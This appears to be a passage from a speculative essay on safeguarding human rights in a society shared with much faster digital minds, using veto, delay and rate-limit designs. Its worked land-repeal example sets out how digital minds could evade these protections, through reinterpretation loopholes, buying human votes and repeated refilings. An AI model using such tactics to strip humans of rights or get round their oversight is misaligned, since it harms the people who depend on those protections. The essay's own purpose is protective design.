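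Regular confirmation could catch changes that no veto covered. In Canada, when a legislature overrides certain constitutional rights, the override expires after five years unless the legislature renews it, which normally leaves time for an election. A mixed society could similarly make any new interpretation of a human right expire after a few calendar years unless human voters confirmed it.

Making the right itself expire would be risky, because digital minds would need only one human vote with low turnout or one successful campaign to be rid of it, while humans would have to win every time to keep it. If new readings of the right expire instead, the old protection returns when humans pay no attention. But digital minds would then live under provisional law for thousands of subjective years, and might lose a sensible reform because too few humans voted.

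### Making interpretations wait

Courts could also delay the effect of their own rulings. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the country's ban on assisted dying but left the ban in force for 12 months so that Parliament could respond. A mixed society could require a 90-day delay before any ruling that weakened a foundational human right took effect. During the delay, the old interpretation would still apply and humans could call a vote.

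The delay should not cover every ruling. If it did, a digital mind that a court had found to be wrongfully imprisoned would spend another 246 subjective years in prison. Limiting the delay to rulings that reduce human protection would avoid this. But a court could then escape the delay by claiming that it was only explaining what the rule had always meant, or by reducing protection in many steps, each too small to count. Human judges, or the permanent human office, would need the power to classify a ruling as a change and to add up the small steps.

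### Earlier copies as judges

An earlier saved state of a digital mind is a source of evidence that human courts have never had. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that such a state could observe the effects of later changes to the mind and then approve or veto the changes. They propose this as a safeguard against harmful mental modification, for example when new goals have removed a mind's wish to change back.

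The idea could be extended to legal interpretation, although Bostrom and Shulman do not do so. A society would save copies of several digital drafters on the day it adopted a foundational rule. If a court later considered a new reading of the rule, it would restart the copies, show them the case and ask whether the reading matched what they had agreed to. At a ratio of 1,000, a rule adopted five calendar years ago would be 5,000 subjective years old, but the copies would remember the vote as if it had just happened.

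The copies would know nothing of the intervening millennia, so somebody would have to brief them, and a biased briefing could produce the answer the briefer wanted. Each side should therefore present its own account. The copies might also sympathize with their later selves against humans. If they could block every new reading, minds from the past would be actively controlling later generations, which would worsen the dead-hand problem. Treating their answer as evidence, or letting it trigger a human vote, would be safer than making it final. The copies would also have interests of their own, including in what happened to them after they answered.

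Humans could do much of this work without any copying. Someone who voted for the rule five calendar years ago would usually still be alive, and could serve as a witness to a vote that took place 5,000 subjective years ago for the digital minds. Human memory is less exact than a saved state, but humans would be harder to store, edit or brief in isolation.

### Why not ban private deliberation?

A society that feared prior agreement might ban digital minds from discussing an amendment before someone files it. Such a ban would have made the Torekov meeting illegal. It would also be unequal unless it applied to humans' private conversations about politics.

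Enforcing a ban on agreement outside the amendment process would mean reading thoughts, because one mind could argue both sides of a question internally, and copies with the same goals could reach the same plan without exchanging a message. The forgetting inspectors described earlier could look for such plans, but they would have to decide which thoughts about the law were forbidden. Even a digital mind working out how to defend human property would need to imagine an attack on it.

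Bostrom and Shulman think the law may have to monitor and restrict some private thought, because a powerful AI might create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". But planning an amendment, unlike mind crime, harms nobody until somebody acts on the plan.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights similarly lets governments restrict how people act on their beliefs in some circumstances, but not what they think. A mixed society could apply this distinction by regulating contracts, official decisions and transfers of property, where a plan begins to affect other people. Fast minds would still be free to prepare, so humans would have to rely for protection on the time and powers they had afterwards.

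### A repeal at 1,000 times human speed

Suppose a constitution says that nobody may take a human's land without paying its market price, and digital minds running 1,000 times as fast as humans want to repeal this right. Amendments take effect after 90 days. With the help of loyal AI assistants, humans need 81 days to respond, as in the earlier land titles example. In one version of the society, the humans' referendum is only advisory, and in the other it can veto the repeal.

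| Calendar day | Subjective time since filing | Without a veto | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days before filing | – | Digital factions spend 5.5 subjective years agreeing on terms | The same |
| 0 | 0 | They file and approve the repeal within an hour | The same |
| 1 | 2.7 years | Buyers divide up the land in advance by contract | Few buyers sign, because they expect a veto |
| 11 | 30 years | Humans understand the repeal, and many try to sell | Humans understand the repeal and start collecting signatures |
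| 51 | 140 years | Campaigners have enough signatures for an advisory vote | Campaigners have enough signatures for a binding vote |
| 81 | 222 years | Humans vote against the repeal, with no legal effect | Humans vote against the repeal, and it fails |
| 90 | 246 years | The registry starts transferring land without payment | The right remains in force |

The veto also affects prices before anybody votes. If buyers think there is a 95% chance that the repeal will succeed and make the title worthless, they will pay only about $50,000 for a farm otherwise worth $1 million. If they expect a veto and put the chance of repeal at 5%, they will pay about $950,000.

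Without a veto, digital minds might not have to wait until day 90. On day 12, a digital court could rule that "market price" means the price on the day of the taking. The government could then take the farm for $50,000 while still complying with the wording of the old right. Human courts have faced this problem, and many countries calculate compensation as though the scheme that changed the land's value did not exist. Writing that method into the constitution would prevent this workaround, as would delaying the court's new interpretation by 90 days.

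A collective veto may still not protect an individual farmer. If only one human in ten owned land, digital minds could offer every human $20,000 to approve the repeal, and most voters would gain from accepting. Requiring a separate majority among human landowners would make this harder, but a majority of owners could still accept payment for a repeal that harms the rest.

Digital minds could also file the same repeal again on day 82. Humans would then have to organize another campaign immediately, and would lose the right the first time they were too tired or distracted to finish one. A rate limit would help if it counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. A limit of one attempt a year would give humans about nine months between campaigns.

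Even if all these protections worked, the digital legislature could still impose the tax on the land's full rental value, leaving the farmer with a valid title to a farm that earned nothing. To prevent this, the delay and the veto would have to cover any law that took most of the income a human earned from land. Digital minds would have good reason to resist this rule, because it would give humans a say over ordinary taxes as well as the constitution.
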